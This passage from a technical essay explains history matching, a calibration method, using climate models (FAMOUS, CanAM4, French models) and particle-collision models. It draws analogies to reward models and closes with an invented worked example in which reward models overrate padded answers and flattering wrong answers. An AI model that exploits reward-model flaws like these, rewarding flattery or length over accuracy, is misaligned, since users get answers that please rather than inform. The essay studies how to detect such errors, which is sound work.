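Scores can't confirm the assumption either, because Afrin and Shihab proved that scores don't identify shared error. For any function f, we can keep every score and every measure of disagreement among the reward models the same and still choose a target judgment so far from the scores that the bound fails, so we can test the bound only with outside judgments.

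The evidence from such tests is discouraging for ensembles. Disagreement among ensemble members predicted error only weakly in Gleave and Irving's experiment, and it did not stop Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles from rewarding lists.

The invented medical answer had an average score of 1.6 and a target of −0.5. If the retrained models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the penalty at τ = 0.5 is 0.16, which lowers the answer's score only to 1.44. A sound answer with an average score of 1.0 and the same spread also loses 0.16, so the bad answer would still rank first, however strong the penalty.

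Disagreement among annotators, σ_h, doesn't reliably measure the rating discrepancy. If nearly everyone prefers a flattering answer, σ_h is small where the discrepancy is large. On matters of taste, σ_h may be large although nobody is mistaken. Yan and colleagues found that their human annotators agreed with domain experts only about 70% of the time. An ensemble trained on such annotators' labels may contain no member that represents the experts' view, and taking the worst case over the ensemble would then not account for that view either.

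Yu and colleagues' penalty has better support because they tested it against correct answers and because it measures how unusual an answer is rather than whether reward models disagree. It should help when errors occur mainly in strange answers. It would probably help less with lists or confident mistakes, which are common in ordinary text.

The formula from Hahami and colleagues accepts any distribution for the reward, so a developer could include discrepancy in it, although they don't take this step. If v(x) is the variance of the discrepancy, and it is independent of the ensemble's error, the normal version becomes

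μ(x) + b(x) − (σ²(x) + v(x))/2τ,

where b(x) is the expected discrepancy. To change what the language model learns, b or v must differ between answers, for example by making v larger for answers unlike those with known target judgments. To estimate how quickly v should grow, the developer would need careful judgments of answers from late in training, where the ordinary ratings are least informative.

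## Forests in the FAMOUS climate model: how history matching works

A rough estimate of a simulator's discrepancy may be enough to rule out bad parameter settings, even though it can't identify the best ones. History matching relies on this. An analyst compares the simulator's output with observations, discards every setting whose output differs from them by more than the stated uncertainties can explain, and keeps the rest without ranking them. Craig, Goldstein and colleagues developed the method in the 1990s for simulators of oil reservoirs, and Vernon, Goldstein and Bower applied it to galaxy formation in 2010. *Using history matching for prior choice* (Wang, Nott and colleagues, 2016) lists other uses in models of rainfall run-off, climate and infectious disease.

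### Implausibility

Each parameter setting θ gets a score called its implausibility:

I(θ) = |z − E[f(θ)]| / √(V_em(θ) + V_dis + V_obs).

Here z is the observation, f(θ) is the simulator's output and E[f(θ)] is the emulator's prediction of that output. The three variances describe the emulator's error, the discrepancy and the measurement error. They add because the analyst assumes the three errors are independent. *The importance of uncertainty quantification in model reproducibility* (Volodina and Challenor, 2021) describes the standard version, in which the discrepancy has a mean of zero. An analyst who expects the simulator to err in a particular direction can add the expected discrepancy to the prediction before comparing it with z.

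The simple machine has a true β of 0.65 and a real output of 2.17 at an effort of 4. Its simulator is a formula, so it needs no emulator. Suppose the measurement is exactly right but has a stated standard deviation of 0.05. If the analyst allows for no discrepancy, the true β has an implausibility of 8.7. If the analyst gives the discrepancy a standard deviation of 0.2, the implausibility drops to 2.1. With a cutoff of 3, the analyst now keeps the true value, along with every other value from 0.39 to 0.70. Repeating the measurement a thousand times would hardly narrow that range, because it would reduce V_obs but not V_dis.

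The usual cutoff is 3, which *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning* (Garbuno-Inigo, DiazDelaO and Zuev, 2020) justifies with Pukelsheim's three-sigma rule. Any continuous quantity whose distribution has a single peak falls more than three standard deviations from its mean less than 5% of the time. For a normal distribution the figure is only 0.3%, but the rule is useful because the analyst doesn't have to know the distribution's exact shape.

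The cutoff limits the risk of discarding a good setting but not the risk of keeping a bad one, because a score can be low either when the output is close to the observation or when the uncertainties are large. Analysts therefore describe the surviving settings as "not ruled out yet".

### Several observations at once

When a model has several outputs, each has its own observation and its own implausibility. The simplest rule discards a setting if any of its implausibilities is above 3. But a good setting is more likely to fail at least one comparison as the number of comparisons grows. *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026), which calibrates simulators of particle collisions, describes a similar effect for measurements. If each of 29 measured quantities has a 95% chance of lying within its error range, and the errors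 are independent, the chance that all 29 do is 0.95²⁹, or 23%.

Bad luck is not the only danger. One faulty emulator, or one discrepancy that nobody suspected, can eliminate settings that are fine in every other respect. Vernon and colleagues guarded against this by using the second- or third-highest score instead of the highest. Another option is to combine all the outputs:

I²(θ) = (E[f(θ)] − z)ᵀ V⁻¹ (E[f(θ)] − z),

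where z and E[f(θ)] are now lists and V is the matrix of the combined variances and covariances. This takes account of errors that tend to occur together, but the analyst has to specify the correlations. It also needs a larger cutoff, because at a good setting the average of I² equals the number of outputs.

### Waves of new runs

An emulator fitted to a limited number of runs is usually too uncertain to rule out much at first. History matching therefore proceeds in rounds, or waves:

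1. Choose a range for each parameter, and spread simulator runs over all the combinations.
2. Fit an emulator to each output that looks informative.
3. Use the emulators to score a very large number of settings, and discard those above the cutoff.
4. Run the simulator at new settings spread over the region that remains, and fit new emulators there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the region stops shrinking, the emulators' uncertainty is small compared with the other uncertainties, or no settings remain.

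For example, suppose the emulator predicts a forest fraction for a region that is 0.2 below the observed fraction. If the emulator's standard deviation is 0.06, the measurement's is 0.05 and there is no discrepancy, the implausibility is 2.6 and history matching keeps the setting. New model runs at nearby settings might reduce the emulator's standard deviation to 0.02. If the prediction stays the same, the implausibility rises to 3.7 and history matching rules out the setting.

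More runs can only shrink V_em, so once the other two variances dominate, more computing is pointless.

The outputs used to rule out settings can also change from wave to wave. If one output has ruled out a setting, good agreement on another can't bring it back, so an analyst can save an output that is hard to emulate for a later wave. A search for the single best fit needs every output from the start, because each one affects which setting is best.

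### How it differs from Bayesian calibration

The Kennedy–O'Hagan method produces a probability distribution for θ, so the analyst must specify full distributions for the parameters, the discrepancy and the noise. History matching needs only means and variances. The emulators of Iskauskas and colleagues use the same matrix formulas as the Gaussian processes at Tomsk, but don't assume that anything is normally distributed.

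History matching also depends less on believing that one setting is correct. Volodina and Challenor do start from a "best input", at which the simulator differs from reality only by the discrepancy. But in practice the analyst checks whether each setting could be that input, and any number can pass. Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues argue that when modellers don't understand the discrepancy well, it makes little sense to interpret one value as optimal, and a collection of acceptable settings is a more reasonable goal.

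The most important difference between history matching and Bayesian calibration appears when the simulator fits badly at every setting. Suppose there are only two settings, with outputs 6 and 8 standard deviations from the observation. With normal errors and equal prior probabilities, Bayes' theorem favours the first by a factor of exp((64 − 36)/2), or about 1.2 million. The posterior would put almost all its probability on a setting that fits terribly, whereas history matching would discard both. A careful Bayesian would notice the problem by checking the fit, but this is an additional step. History matching can rule out every setting in a global model too.

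A drawback of history matching is that it doesn't assign probabilities to the settings it keeps. A setting that scores 0.5 isn't necessarily more likely than one that scores 2.5, and the share of the parameter space that remains depends on the ranges the analyst chose at the start. Some analysts use history matching first and then run a Bayesian calibration on the remaining settings.

### One hundred runs of FAMOUS

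FAMOUS is a low-resolution version of HadCM3, a climate model from Britain's Met Office, and runs about ten times faster. It simulates vegetation as well as the atmosphere and ocean. *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model* (McNeall, Williams and colleagues, 2016) used an existing set of 100 runs that varied seven land-surface parameters. Each run simulated 200 years of pre-industrial climate so that the forests could reach equilibrium with it.

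The study compared simulated forest cover with observations in the Amazon, Central Africa, South East Asia and North America. The two parameters that most influenced the simulated cover were the nitrogen content of leaves, which makes plants more productive, and the soil moisture below which plants run short of water. Raising leaf nitrogen increases forest cover and raising the moisture threshold reduces it, so many combinations of the two give the same cover.

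None of the 100 runs used the default settings, so McNeall and colleagues used an emulator to estimate the model's output at those settings. Three of the four forests were about right, but the Amazon forest covered only about 0.3 of its region, compared with about 0.6 in reality. On expert advice, they gave each observation a standard deviation of 0.05. With no allowance for discrepancy, the implausibility of the defaults was 3.99 for the Amazon, 1.24 for South East Asia, 0.56 for Central Africa and 0.27 for North America.

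The Amazon alone therefore ruled out the defaults. McNeall and colleagues then scored 10,000 other settings by their highest implausibility, and about 12% survived.

### Is the Amazon wrong, or are the parameters?

McNeall and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to conclude that the defaults are bad and to choose new parameters from the surviving 12%. Most of the surviving settings were near the edges and corners of the parameter space, where there were few runs and the emulator was uncertain, so they may have survived because of that uncertainty. They were also a compromise, since at a typical surviving setting the emulator's best estimate was too low for the Amazon and too high for the other forests.

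McNeall and colleagues temporarily reduced the observations' standard deviation to 0.01 to isolate the parameter settings that fitted best. The settings that suited the Amazon hardly overlapped with those that suited the other three forests. Settings chosen for the other forests produced an Amazon only about half its real size, while those chosen for the Amazon made the other tropical forests too extensive by about 0.3 and the North American forest by about 0.15.

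They also checked how often two forests gave the same verdict on a setting, whether to keep it or to discard it.

| Pair of forests | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| South East Asia and Central Africa | 84% |
| Central Africa and North America | 66% |
| South East Asia and North America | 61% |
| Amazon and North America | 40% |
| Amazon and Central Africa | 33% |
| Amazon and South East Asia | 26% |

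A shared error in the other three forests could also produce this pattern. McNeall and colleagues considered this less likely because the three include both tropical forests and the very different forests of North America. They concluded that FAMOUS has a discrepancy in the Amazon.

The second history match used an assumed Amazon discrepancy with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.03. About 57% of the settings now survived, including the defaults. The match excluded only combinations of parameter values, such as too much leaf nitrogen with too little sensitivity to drought, and did not narrow the range of any single parameter.

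Nearly all of this change seems to come from the mean of the discrepancy, not its variance. The score of 3.99 implies a total standard deviation of about 0.075 for the Amazon at the default settings. Adding the discrepancy's standard deviation of 0.03 in quadrature raises that only to 0.081, which would leave the score at 3.7, still above the cutoff. Adding the discrepancy's mean of 0.3 to the prediction removes almost the whole gap between the prediction and the observation.

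This reasoning is partly circular. McNeall and colleagues took the figure of 0.3 from the gap at the default settings, so the defaults were bound to fit the Amazon afterwards, and the second match is no evidence for them. The evidence for the defaults is their good fit to the other three forests and the knowledge scientists used to choose them. McNeall and colleagues acknowledge that the case for adding a discrepancy also depends on the simulator's purpose. Someone who only wants the best prediction of forest cover may have less reason to add one, but someone who wants to improve the simulator needs it to be right for the right reasons.

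Judging each setting by its second-highest score would have been a simpler way to keep the defaults. Their second-highest score is 1.24, low enough to keep them even without an Amazon discrepancy. But this rule ignores whichever forest fits worst at each setting, so it protects against an unknown error without showing where it is.

### Adding the local climate

The first study left two main possible explanations. Trees in the real Amazon may reach deeper water than FAMOUS allows, or the simulated Amazon may have the wrong climate. HadCM3 was already known to produce about 20% too little rain over the Amazon.

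*Correcting a bias in a climate model with an augmented emulator* (McNeall, Williams and colleagues, 2020) tested the second explanation without running the climate model again. Temperature and rainfall are normally outputs of FAMOUS, but the paper used them as inputs to the emulator. Each of the 100 runs supplied three examples, one for each tropical forest, with the same seven land parameters but a different local climate. A single emulator fitted to all 300 examples had an average error of just under 0.03, about half that of separate emulators without the climate inputs.

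They could then replace the simulated temperature and rainfall with the observed values and estimate the forest cover the land parameters would produce. At the default settings, this reduced the Amazon's error from 0.28 to 0.08. The table gives the implausibility of the defaults. The test was strict because it assumed no observation error and a discrepancy standard deviation of only 0.01.

| Forest | With simulated climate | With observed climate |
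|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.94 | 1.31 |
| South East Asia | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| Central Africa | 0.77 | 1.50 |

The share of the parameter space acceptable for all three forests grew from 1.9% to 28%. McNeall and colleagues concluded that they did not need to assume an error in the land surface model, because a simulated Amazon that was too hot and dry could explain the missing forest.

The result supports their earlier decision to keep the defaults. Retuning the land parameters to fit the Amazon would have compensated for an error in the simulated weather, and would probably have made the forest too vigorous once somebody corrected that error. A discrepancy of 0.3 was a reasonable allowance even though nobody yet knew its cause.

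But the correction increased the error for Central Africa from 0.03 to 0.11, possibly because the region's observed climate lies near the edge of what the runs covered. It also reduced the proportion of acceptable settings that South East Asia shares with Central Africa from 74% to 33%. The method assumes that all three forests respond to climate in the same way. No runs had a cool, wet climate, so the emulator may be too uncertain there to exclude bad settings.

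Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A forest returns water to the air, so a simulated Amazon with too few trees will tend to become hotter and drier, as McNeall and colleagues pointed out in 2016. The missing forest may therefore cause part of the climate error. Emulating the existing runs can't show how much, so a new run that held the Amazon's climate at its observed values would be a better test.

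### Particle collisions in 2026

The FAMOUS study used only one wave, partly because McNeall and colleagues worked with an existing set of runs. Iskauskas and colleagues used several waves to calibrate two rival models of hadronisation, the process in which quarks and gluons from a collision turn into the particles that detectors record. They compared the models, AHADIC with 19 parameters and PYTHIA with 23, against 432 measurements from electron–positron collisions. Trying only the highest and lowest value of each of AHADIC's 19 parameters would take 2¹⁹ runs, more than half a million.

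They began with about 1,000 runs of each model and used 800 more in each wave. They fitted emulators to 300 or 350 of these and kept the rest to check the predictions. Because neighbouring measurements were similar, 50 to 70 outputs per wave were enough. After three waves for AHADIC and five for PYTHIA, the runs typically matched at least 390 of the 432 measurements, including many that the emulators had never used.

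The surviving region was about 0.05% of the original volume for AHADIC and less than a trillionth of it for PYTHIA. When there are many parameters, volume shrinks very quickly even if each parameter's range narrows only moderately. The typical parameter still had about 28% of its original range for PYTHIA, since 0.28²³ is roughly the reported volume, and about 67% for AHADIC.

For some pairs of AHADIC parameters, the surviving settings formed two separate clusters. A method that finds one best fit and then measures the uncertainty around it could easily settle in one cluster and miss the other. The two clusters might give similar results for the available measurements but different ones elsewhere, so the stated uncertainty would be too small.

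### Who decides how large the discrepancy is?

One objection to history matching is that its results depend on a variance that somebody has to choose. Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues say that the variance usually comes from experts, and Volodina and Challenor suggest combining expert judgment with runs of a more complex simulator. Perturbing the simulator, as Goldstein and colleagues did with their predator-prey model, can supply the internal part of the variance, but the external part is still a matter of judgment.

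McNeall and colleagues varied the total uncertainty, which they called the tolerance to error, and recorded how much of the parameter space remained. With very little tolerance, each of the three forests outside the Amazon left 40% to 50% of the settings when used alone, and all four forests together left none. North America stopped ruling out any settings once the standard deviation passed 0.07, the other two forests at about 0.1, and the Amazon at 0.15. So an expert who says 0.1 instead of 0.05 can make a useful set of observations nearly useless.

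Leaving the discrepancy out is still a judgment, because it sets V_dis to zero, which in the simple machine eliminates the true value. Bayesian calibration depends on similar choices, since the prior for δ determined which β the simple machine's data favoured. History matching at least puts the choice in one visible number, and an analyst can repeat the calculation with other values, as McNeall and colleagues did. If a setting fails even with the largest discrepancy any expert would defend, the exact value chosen doesn't affect whether that setting is ruled out.

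A more serious problem is that any simulator can pass if the discrepancy is large enough. In the ocean part of HadCM3, Williamson and colleagues found that different parameters could correct a bias that scientists had assumed to be structural. If they had allowed for that bias in the discrepancy, they might never have found the better parameters. Their definition of a structural error offers some protection, because it requires that no change of parameters can remove the bias without causing more serious ones. The Amazon error met this standard for the land parameters, since every setting that fixed it made the other forests less accurate. But this test covered only the parameters that were varied, and the later study traced much of the error to the simulated climate.

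Iskauskas and colleagues faced the same choice in 2026. Besides the random variation between simulations, they added a discrepancy of 1% to 3% of each measurement, a size they acknowledge is difficult to derive from any analysis of the model. They checked the emulators and the surviving region to decide whether it was reasonable. They say that if no settings had survived, they might have had to consider whether the discrepancy was far too small and start again. An empty result is therefore strong evidence against a simulator only if the analyst can defend the size of the discrepancy on other grounds, preferably ones stated before the match.

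## The Canadian atmosphere model: when no setting is acceptable

When history matching rules out every setting, the simulator may be unable to match the observations, the stated discrepancy may be too small, or the comparison may be faulty. Salter, Williamson and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty quantification for computer models with spatial output using calibration-optimal bases*, had to consider all three possibilities for CanAM4, a Canadian model of the global atmosphere whose outputs are maps with thousands of values.

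Salter and colleagues call a match a "terminal case" if every setting would fail even with a perfect emulator. Bayesian calibration gives no clear warning of this because it always returns some posterior distribution, as Iskauskas and colleagues also pointed out in 2026. Salter and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a one-parameter simulator. They ran it at the most probable setting, refitted the emulator, and repeated this 20 times. At first, each new run fitted badly, and the sharp peak of the posterior jumped to a setting that had previously had almost no probability. They compare this to whack-a-mole. The peak eventually settled on the least bad setting, where the output was about 30 standard deviations from the observations. With a climate model, each jump could take weeks of computing, and the money would probably run out before the peak settled.

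### How compression can hide a good setting

A CanAM4 map of the globe has 128 × 64 = 8,192 values. In Salter (2017), *Uncertainty quantification for spatial field data using expensive computer models*, the main step in calculating the implausibility of one setting from a full map took 78 seconds on a desktop computer. History matching needs thousands or millions of these calculations.

The usual shortcut is to describe each map with a few patterns:

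map ≈ average map + c₁ × pattern 1 + … + c_q × pattern q.

The analyst then emulates only the q coefficients. The standard way to choose the patterns is principal component analysis, which finds the ones that account for most of the variation between runs. Analysts typically keep enough patterns to explain 90% or 95% of that variation.

But the observations play no part in this choice. Suppose a map has only two places, and in the first batch of runs the output has a standard deviation of 10 at place 1 and 1 at place 2. A single pattern for place 1 explains 99% of the variation, so the analyst drops the other. Every map rebuilt from the remaining pattern then has the average value at place 2, which we can take to be 0. If the observation there is 5 and the stated uncertainty is 1, every setting has an implausibility of at least 5. Allowing for the variance of the dropped pattern lowers this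 minimum only to 3.5, still above the cutoff of 3. History matching would therefore rule out every setting, even if an untried one produces exactly 5 at place 2.

Salter and colleagues produced this failure in an artificial problem. The simulator had six parameters and a 10 × 10 output map, and the "observations" were its output at a known setting plus noise. Four patterns explained over 95% of the variation across 60 runs, but they could not reproduce a strong diagonal stripe in the observations. Comparing full maps ruled out every setting, including the one that produced the observations. Comparing only the coefficients of the four patterns kept 3.8% of the settings but discarded 58% of the good ones.

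They propose checking for this before building any emulator. Let ẑ be the observed map z as rebuilt from the patterns, and let W be the variance allowed for discrepancy and measurement error. The reconstruction error is

R = (z − ẑ)ᵀ W⁻¹ (z − ẑ).

This is the squared implausibility that the best possible coefficients would have with a perfect emulator. If R is above the cutoff, no setting can be safe. Their remedy is to rotate the patterns, which means mixing them into new ones:

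1. Calculate R using every pattern in the runs. If it is above the cutoff, stop, because no rotation can reduce it further. The analyst needs more runs or a larger W.
2. Otherwise, find the mixture of patterns that reduces R the most while still explaining a minimum share of the variation between runs. Without that minimum, the runs would contain too little information to emulate the coefficient.
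3. Add ordinary principal components of whatever variation remains, until the set explains enough of the total.
4. If R is still above the cutoff, find another mixture and repeat.

In the artificial problem, one mixture and four ordinary patterns were enough. The first wave then kept 31.5% of the settings, including all the good ones. Two more waves reduced the share kept to 3.1% and then 2%.

Comparing coefficients can still go wrong after a rotation, because the usual cutoff for a few coefficients doesn't correspond to the cutoff for a full map. In the second wave of the artificial problem, Salter found that the coefficient cutoff would have kept only 3.6% of the good settings. Salter corrected it by calculating both the coefficient and full-map implausibility for a small sample of settings. *Efficient calibration for high-dimensional computer model output using basis methods* (Salter and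 Williamson, 2019) gives a later, fast method for calculating the full-map implausibility.

Rotation doesn't help when a feature is realistic but in the wrong place. Xu, Williamson and colleagues (2023), in *Feature calibration for computer models*, give the example of an ocean current that fills the bottom row of a 10 × 10 map. A simulation that puts the current one row too high is wrong in 20 cells, while one with no current at all is wrong in 10. The usual implausibility measure therefore favours the simulation with no current. Their alternative compares the shapes of patterns without requiring a fixed location, and they applied it to clouds in a French climate model.

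### The first wave: a tolerance taken from a colour scale

Salter and colleagues varied 13 CanAM4 parameters in 62 runs, each simulating five years with prescribed sea temperatures and sea ice. They compared June-to-August averages of three outputs with observations: cloud overlap, the balance of radiation at the top of the atmosphere, and air temperature by latitude and height.

The modellers had not specified a discrepancy. According to Salter, they were unwilling to call particular errors structural until they had seen whether tuning could remove them. But they routinely looked at maps of the model's errors, in which white meant acceptable, blue too low and red too high. Salter and colleagues turned the white band into a provisional variance called a tolerance to error, which represents how large an error the modellers would accept for now, not an estimate of how large the model's errors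 really are.

All three outputs were terminal cases if the edge of the white band was taken as three standard deviations, and clouds and radiation still were even if it was taken as one. Salter and colleagues concluded that they had been too strict. They rotated the patterns and then enlarged the tolerance until the observed map, as rebuilt from those patterns, would pass.

| Output | White band | Standard deviation from colours | Enlarged standard deviation | Settings kept |
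|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud overlap | ±5 percentage points | 1.7 | 10.8 | 45.5% |
| Radiation balance | ±5 watts per square metre | 1.7 | 11.9 | 83.5% |
| Air temperature | ±2 °C | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2% |

Only 0.9% of the settings passed all three tests. The tolerance was chosen so that some settings would pass, so this result doesn't show that CanAM4 is accurate, and Salter calls the percentages somewhat arbitrary. The percentages were useful for deciding where to run the model next. Rotation also allowed a smaller tolerance for temperature. The reconstruction error per value was 6.6 with the rotated patterns and 16.9 with the standard ones, so the standard patterns would have needed a standard deviation about 1.6 times as large.

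### The second wave: warm air over the South Pole

The modelling centre ran 50 new settings from the surviving region, and 49 of the runs finished. Some improved on the standard version of CanAM4 for one output, but none improved on it for all three. The best run for radiation removed most of a large error in the western Pacific but had a larger error over Russia.

All the runs from both waves were much too warm over the South Pole. The rotated patterns had let the emulators search for settings without this error, so its persistence suggested a structural cause. With the same tolerance everywhere on the temperature map, the second wave ruled out every setting.

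Salter and colleagues then gave this error its own discrepancy. They selected the places around the South Pole where at least half of the runs were wrong by more than 7 °C, and made the variance there 100 times as large as elsewhere. After rescaling, the standard deviation was about 12.7 °C in the selected area and 1.3 °C elsewhere. The new discrepancy was therefore stricter than the old one outside the selected area, where tuning might still help.

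The researchers no longer believed the discrepancy used in the old temperature test, so they also discarded that test's results. This enlarged the first wave's surviving region from 0.9% to 41.4%. The second wave, which used the new discrepancy, reduced it to 0.03%.

Taking these steps in order protects modellers from giving up too early on a fixable error, as could have happened with the ocean bias in HadCM3. But two waves don't prove that the error is structural. The modellers could have varied many more than 13 parameters, and the runs may have missed a narrow region of parameter space where the error disappears. Salter and colleagues let the climate modellers decide how much evidence is enough.

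The size of the new discrepancy is also open to question, because Salter chose the factor of 100 partly because it left some settings acceptable. The error was always in the same direction, so an expected discrepancy of several degrees might have described it better than a large variance centred on zero. McNeall and colleagues used a nonzero expected discrepancy, 0.3, for the Amazon.

### How modellers tune climate models

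Climate modellers usually call calibration "tuning", and for a long time they did it by hand. Salter and colleagues describe how modellers changed a parameter, ran the model again, and kept the change if the new run seemed better than the best one so far. In 2018, no major centre used formal statistical methods for tuning. Ferster, Mignot and colleagues report in *Linking Atmosphere‐Only and Coupled Climate Simulations Through Perturbed Parameter Ensembles* that the French model IPSL-CM6A-LR needed three years of bug fixes, improvements and manual tuning. Much of that work concerned sea ice and the global average temperature.

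French centres have since taken up history matching. Roehrig (2022), in *Addressing the calibration bottleneck using machine learning*, applied it to CNRM-CM6-1, a model from Météo-France, the national weather service. Modellers had tuned the model one or two parameters at a time. Roehrig varied 46 parameters at once, in waves of 400 one-year simulations, and compared the simulations with 63 observed quantities. After the first wave, 0.66% of the settings remained, and by the eighth the remaining region had shrunk by eight orders of magnitude.

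Ferster and colleagues narrowed the search with simulations that needed little computing power before running more demanding ones. They began by simulating a single column of the atmosphere and comparing its clouds with those in very detailed simulations. Forty rounds of this ruled out 71.7% of the settings. They then ran the global atmosphere and compared it with satellite measurements of radiation and with rainfall data. One round raised the share ruled out to 97.9%, and a few more raised it to 98.8%. Finally, they ran 120 settings with a simulated ocean.

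*Mise au point du couplé IPSLCM7/FastTrac* (2025), by LMDZ, the team behind the atmospheric part of the IPSL model, lists repeated history matching among the choices for the next version, IPSL-CM7. The stated aim is to tune it "as well" as the previous generation. In Germany, Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to another atmosphere model in *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*.

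Even with history matching, climate modellers still have to choose the targets, the parameter ranges and the tolerances.

Four lessons from this experience seem useful for reward models. The climate studies don't discuss reward models, so the comparisons are inferences.

### Separate a poor setting from a structural limit

Roehrig says that manual tuning often left modellers unable to tell whether CNRM-CM6-1 had a structural limit or was badly calibrated. History matching gave a clearer answer for upper-air temperatures. Runs that were accurate near the equator disappeared in later waves because they conflicted with other targets. Roehrig concluded that the model most likely can't match upper-air temperatures at both the equator and the Arctic while meeting the other targets. None of the runs in the eight waves met all 63 targets, although a few met all but one. But the waves had not fully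 converged, and Roehrig thought some tolerances needed revision.

A developer whose reward model overrates lists could similarly retrain it with other network sizes, data mixtures and training settings before treating the error as a discrepancy. The comparison with the atmosphere model is imperfect because ratings, unlike the temperature at the South Pole, depend on the instructions given to raters. If every reward model disagrees with the ratings, clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

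### Keep some observations out of tuning

An imbalance of one watt per square metre at the top of the atmosphere changes a model's global average surface temperature by roughly 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Modellers can therefore adjust the temperature considerably within the uncertainties in the radiation balance, and Roehrig describes a model's present-day average as mostly a result of tuning. A correct average is therefore weak evidence that the model is good. Roehrig compared selected settings with older models on measures that included air pressure and winds, which were not among the 63 targets.

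Parameters can fit the tuning data closely and still be wrong. In *Exploring the Potential of History Matching for Land Surface Model Calibration*, Raoult, Beylat and colleagues generated artificial observations from a land model with known parameters. Two standard best-fit methods matched the observations closely, but their stated ranges sometimes excluded the true parameters. History matching fitted somewhat less closely but did not rule out the true parameters. The choice among well-fitting parameters can greatly affect predictions. *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections* (2023) found settings of one climate model that all agreed with present-day observations but produced different amounts of future warming.

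For reward models, this would mean setting aside some careful human judgments and not using them to train the reward model, choose between versions or estimate the discrepancy. But the language model's answers change during training, so these judgments lose their value faster than climate records do, and developers would need to keep collecting new ones.

### Check processes as well as totals

Two errors can cancel in a total. As an invented example, suppose real clouds cover 50% of a region and reflect 40% of the sunlight that hits them, or 20% of the region's sunlight. A model with 40% cover and 50% reflection gets the same total. If warming then removes clouds from 5% of the region, the total falls to 18% in reality but to 17.5% in the model, so the model exaggerates the change even though it matched the present.

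Many climate models simulate clouds that are too few and too bright. Coulon--Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque (2024) asked in *Exemple d'utilisation d'HighTune explorer pour étudier les compensations d'erreurs* whether tuning to radiation totals could be a cause. These models calculate radiation with simplified assumptions about how clouds overlap, how uneven they are, and how light passes through their sides. If that calculation is wrong, tuning can compensate by making the clouds wrong too. Comparing a single column with detailed cloud simulations first, as Ferster and colleagues did, makes this less likely.

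Some cancellation is deliberate. Ferster and colleagues aimed for an imbalance of 2.7 watts per square metre in their atmosphere-only runs because earlier experience had shown that this gave a steady climate once they added the ocean. They attribute the offset partly to the model's imperfect conservation of energy. Such a target is reasonable for one model, but we have no reason to expect it to suit another.

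A reward model could also give the right overall score by overrating an answer's confident tone and underrating its accuracy. Developers could check for this by collecting separate judgments of accuracy, tone and length, and by changing one feature of an answer at a time. The comparison with clouds is imperfect because physics determines how cloud cover and brightness combine, and instruments can measure each, whereas no law determines how accuracy and tone should combine into a verdict, and raters may not be able to judge one without being influenced by the other.

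### Do not count related models as independent

FAMOUS is a simplified version of HadCM3, so an analyst who treated the two models as independent evidence about the Amazon's climate would put too much trust in their agreement. Models from different centres can also be related. Ferster and colleagues mention that the parameter controlling how fast ice crystals fall in their model also appears in other atmosphere models.

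Tuning also links the two French models. The teams led by Roehrig and Ferster both used satellite radiation data from CERES-EBAF and rainfall data from the Global Precipitation Climatology Project. If the models agree on present-day radiation or rainfall, part of the reason is that both were tuned to the same data, and any error in those data could affect both. Neither team measured how strongly the models' errors are correlated, so their studies give a reason for caution but not an effective number of independent models.

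Reward models can be related in the same ways, through a common pretrained model or common preference data, and panels of them do share errors. Developers should therefore estimate how correlated the errors are before treating agreement as confirmation. This is harder than for climate models, whose errors scientists can measure against repeated observations of the same atmosphere. For open-ended answers, developers would first have to build a trustworthy record of the judgment the reward models are meant to predict.

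## A worked history match of three reward models

Nobody seems to have published a history match of a reward model or an AI judge. Five searches of arXiv in December 2026 found none, although one could exist elsewhere or under another name. Several papers contain some of the parts a history match would need.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines an explicit discrepancy term as the probability that an AI judge prefers one answer to another, minus the probability that the target human population does. It uses this term to analyse how a judge's errors shift a reward fitted to the judge's labels, not to rule out settings.

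For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different learning rates, numbers of passes over the data, starting models and preference datasets. An emulator could learn from runs like these how the settings affect a reward model's behaviour.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, come closest to building such an emulator. Their settings are the weights on individual pairs of answers in the training data. They took one trained reward model, sampled many slightly altered versions of its network, and checked whether versions that did worse on a given training pair also did worse on parts of a benchmark. The covariance between the two gives a linear prediction of how putting more weight on that pair would change the benchmark results. They then worked backwards from the changes they wanted to the weights that should produce them.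 However, their target was a direction of change, whereas history matching needs an observed human rate with a stated uncertainty.

### Three settings and two behaviours

In this invented example, the reward model is the simulator, and its parameters are four training settings: the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the share of extra training pairs in which a padded answer loses, and the share in which a flattering answer loses. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022) gives a rule of thumb of at least 10 simulator runs per parameter, so the developer trains 40 reward models and fits an emulator to each behaviour of interest.

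There are two such behaviours. When two answers are equally good, people choose the longer one 55% of the time. When one answer is correct and the other is flattering but wrong, experts choose the flattering one 10% of the time.

The reward model's figure for the same pairs is its average predicted probability that the longer answer is preferred, σ(score difference). Counting how often it scores the longer answer higher would be a mistake. If 55% of raters preferred the longer answer in every pair, a model that had learned this perfectly would score the longer answer higher every time, and the count would be 100%.

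The standard deviations are 0.02 for the observation, 0.02 for the emulator and 0.03 for the discrepancy, which combine to √(0.02² + 0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.041. Getting the observation's standard deviation down to 0.02 takes about 620 independent choices for length and 225 for flattery. With 100 choices for length, it would be 0.05, too large to rule out any of the three models below on length.

Models A, B and C are three combinations of settings that nobody has trained yet. The table gives the emulator's predictions.

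| Model | Chooses the longer answer | Implausibility | Chooses the flattering wrong answer | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 4.1 | not needed | |
| B | 0.64 | 2.2 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 2.4 |

A's score on length, for example, is (0.72 − 0.55)/0.041 = 4.1. With a cutoff of 3, length rules out A and flattery rules out B, so only C remains. A developer who had checked only length would have kept B. C may still be poor, since it would choose the flattering wrong answer twice as often as the experts do.

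The outcome depends heavily on the discrepancy:

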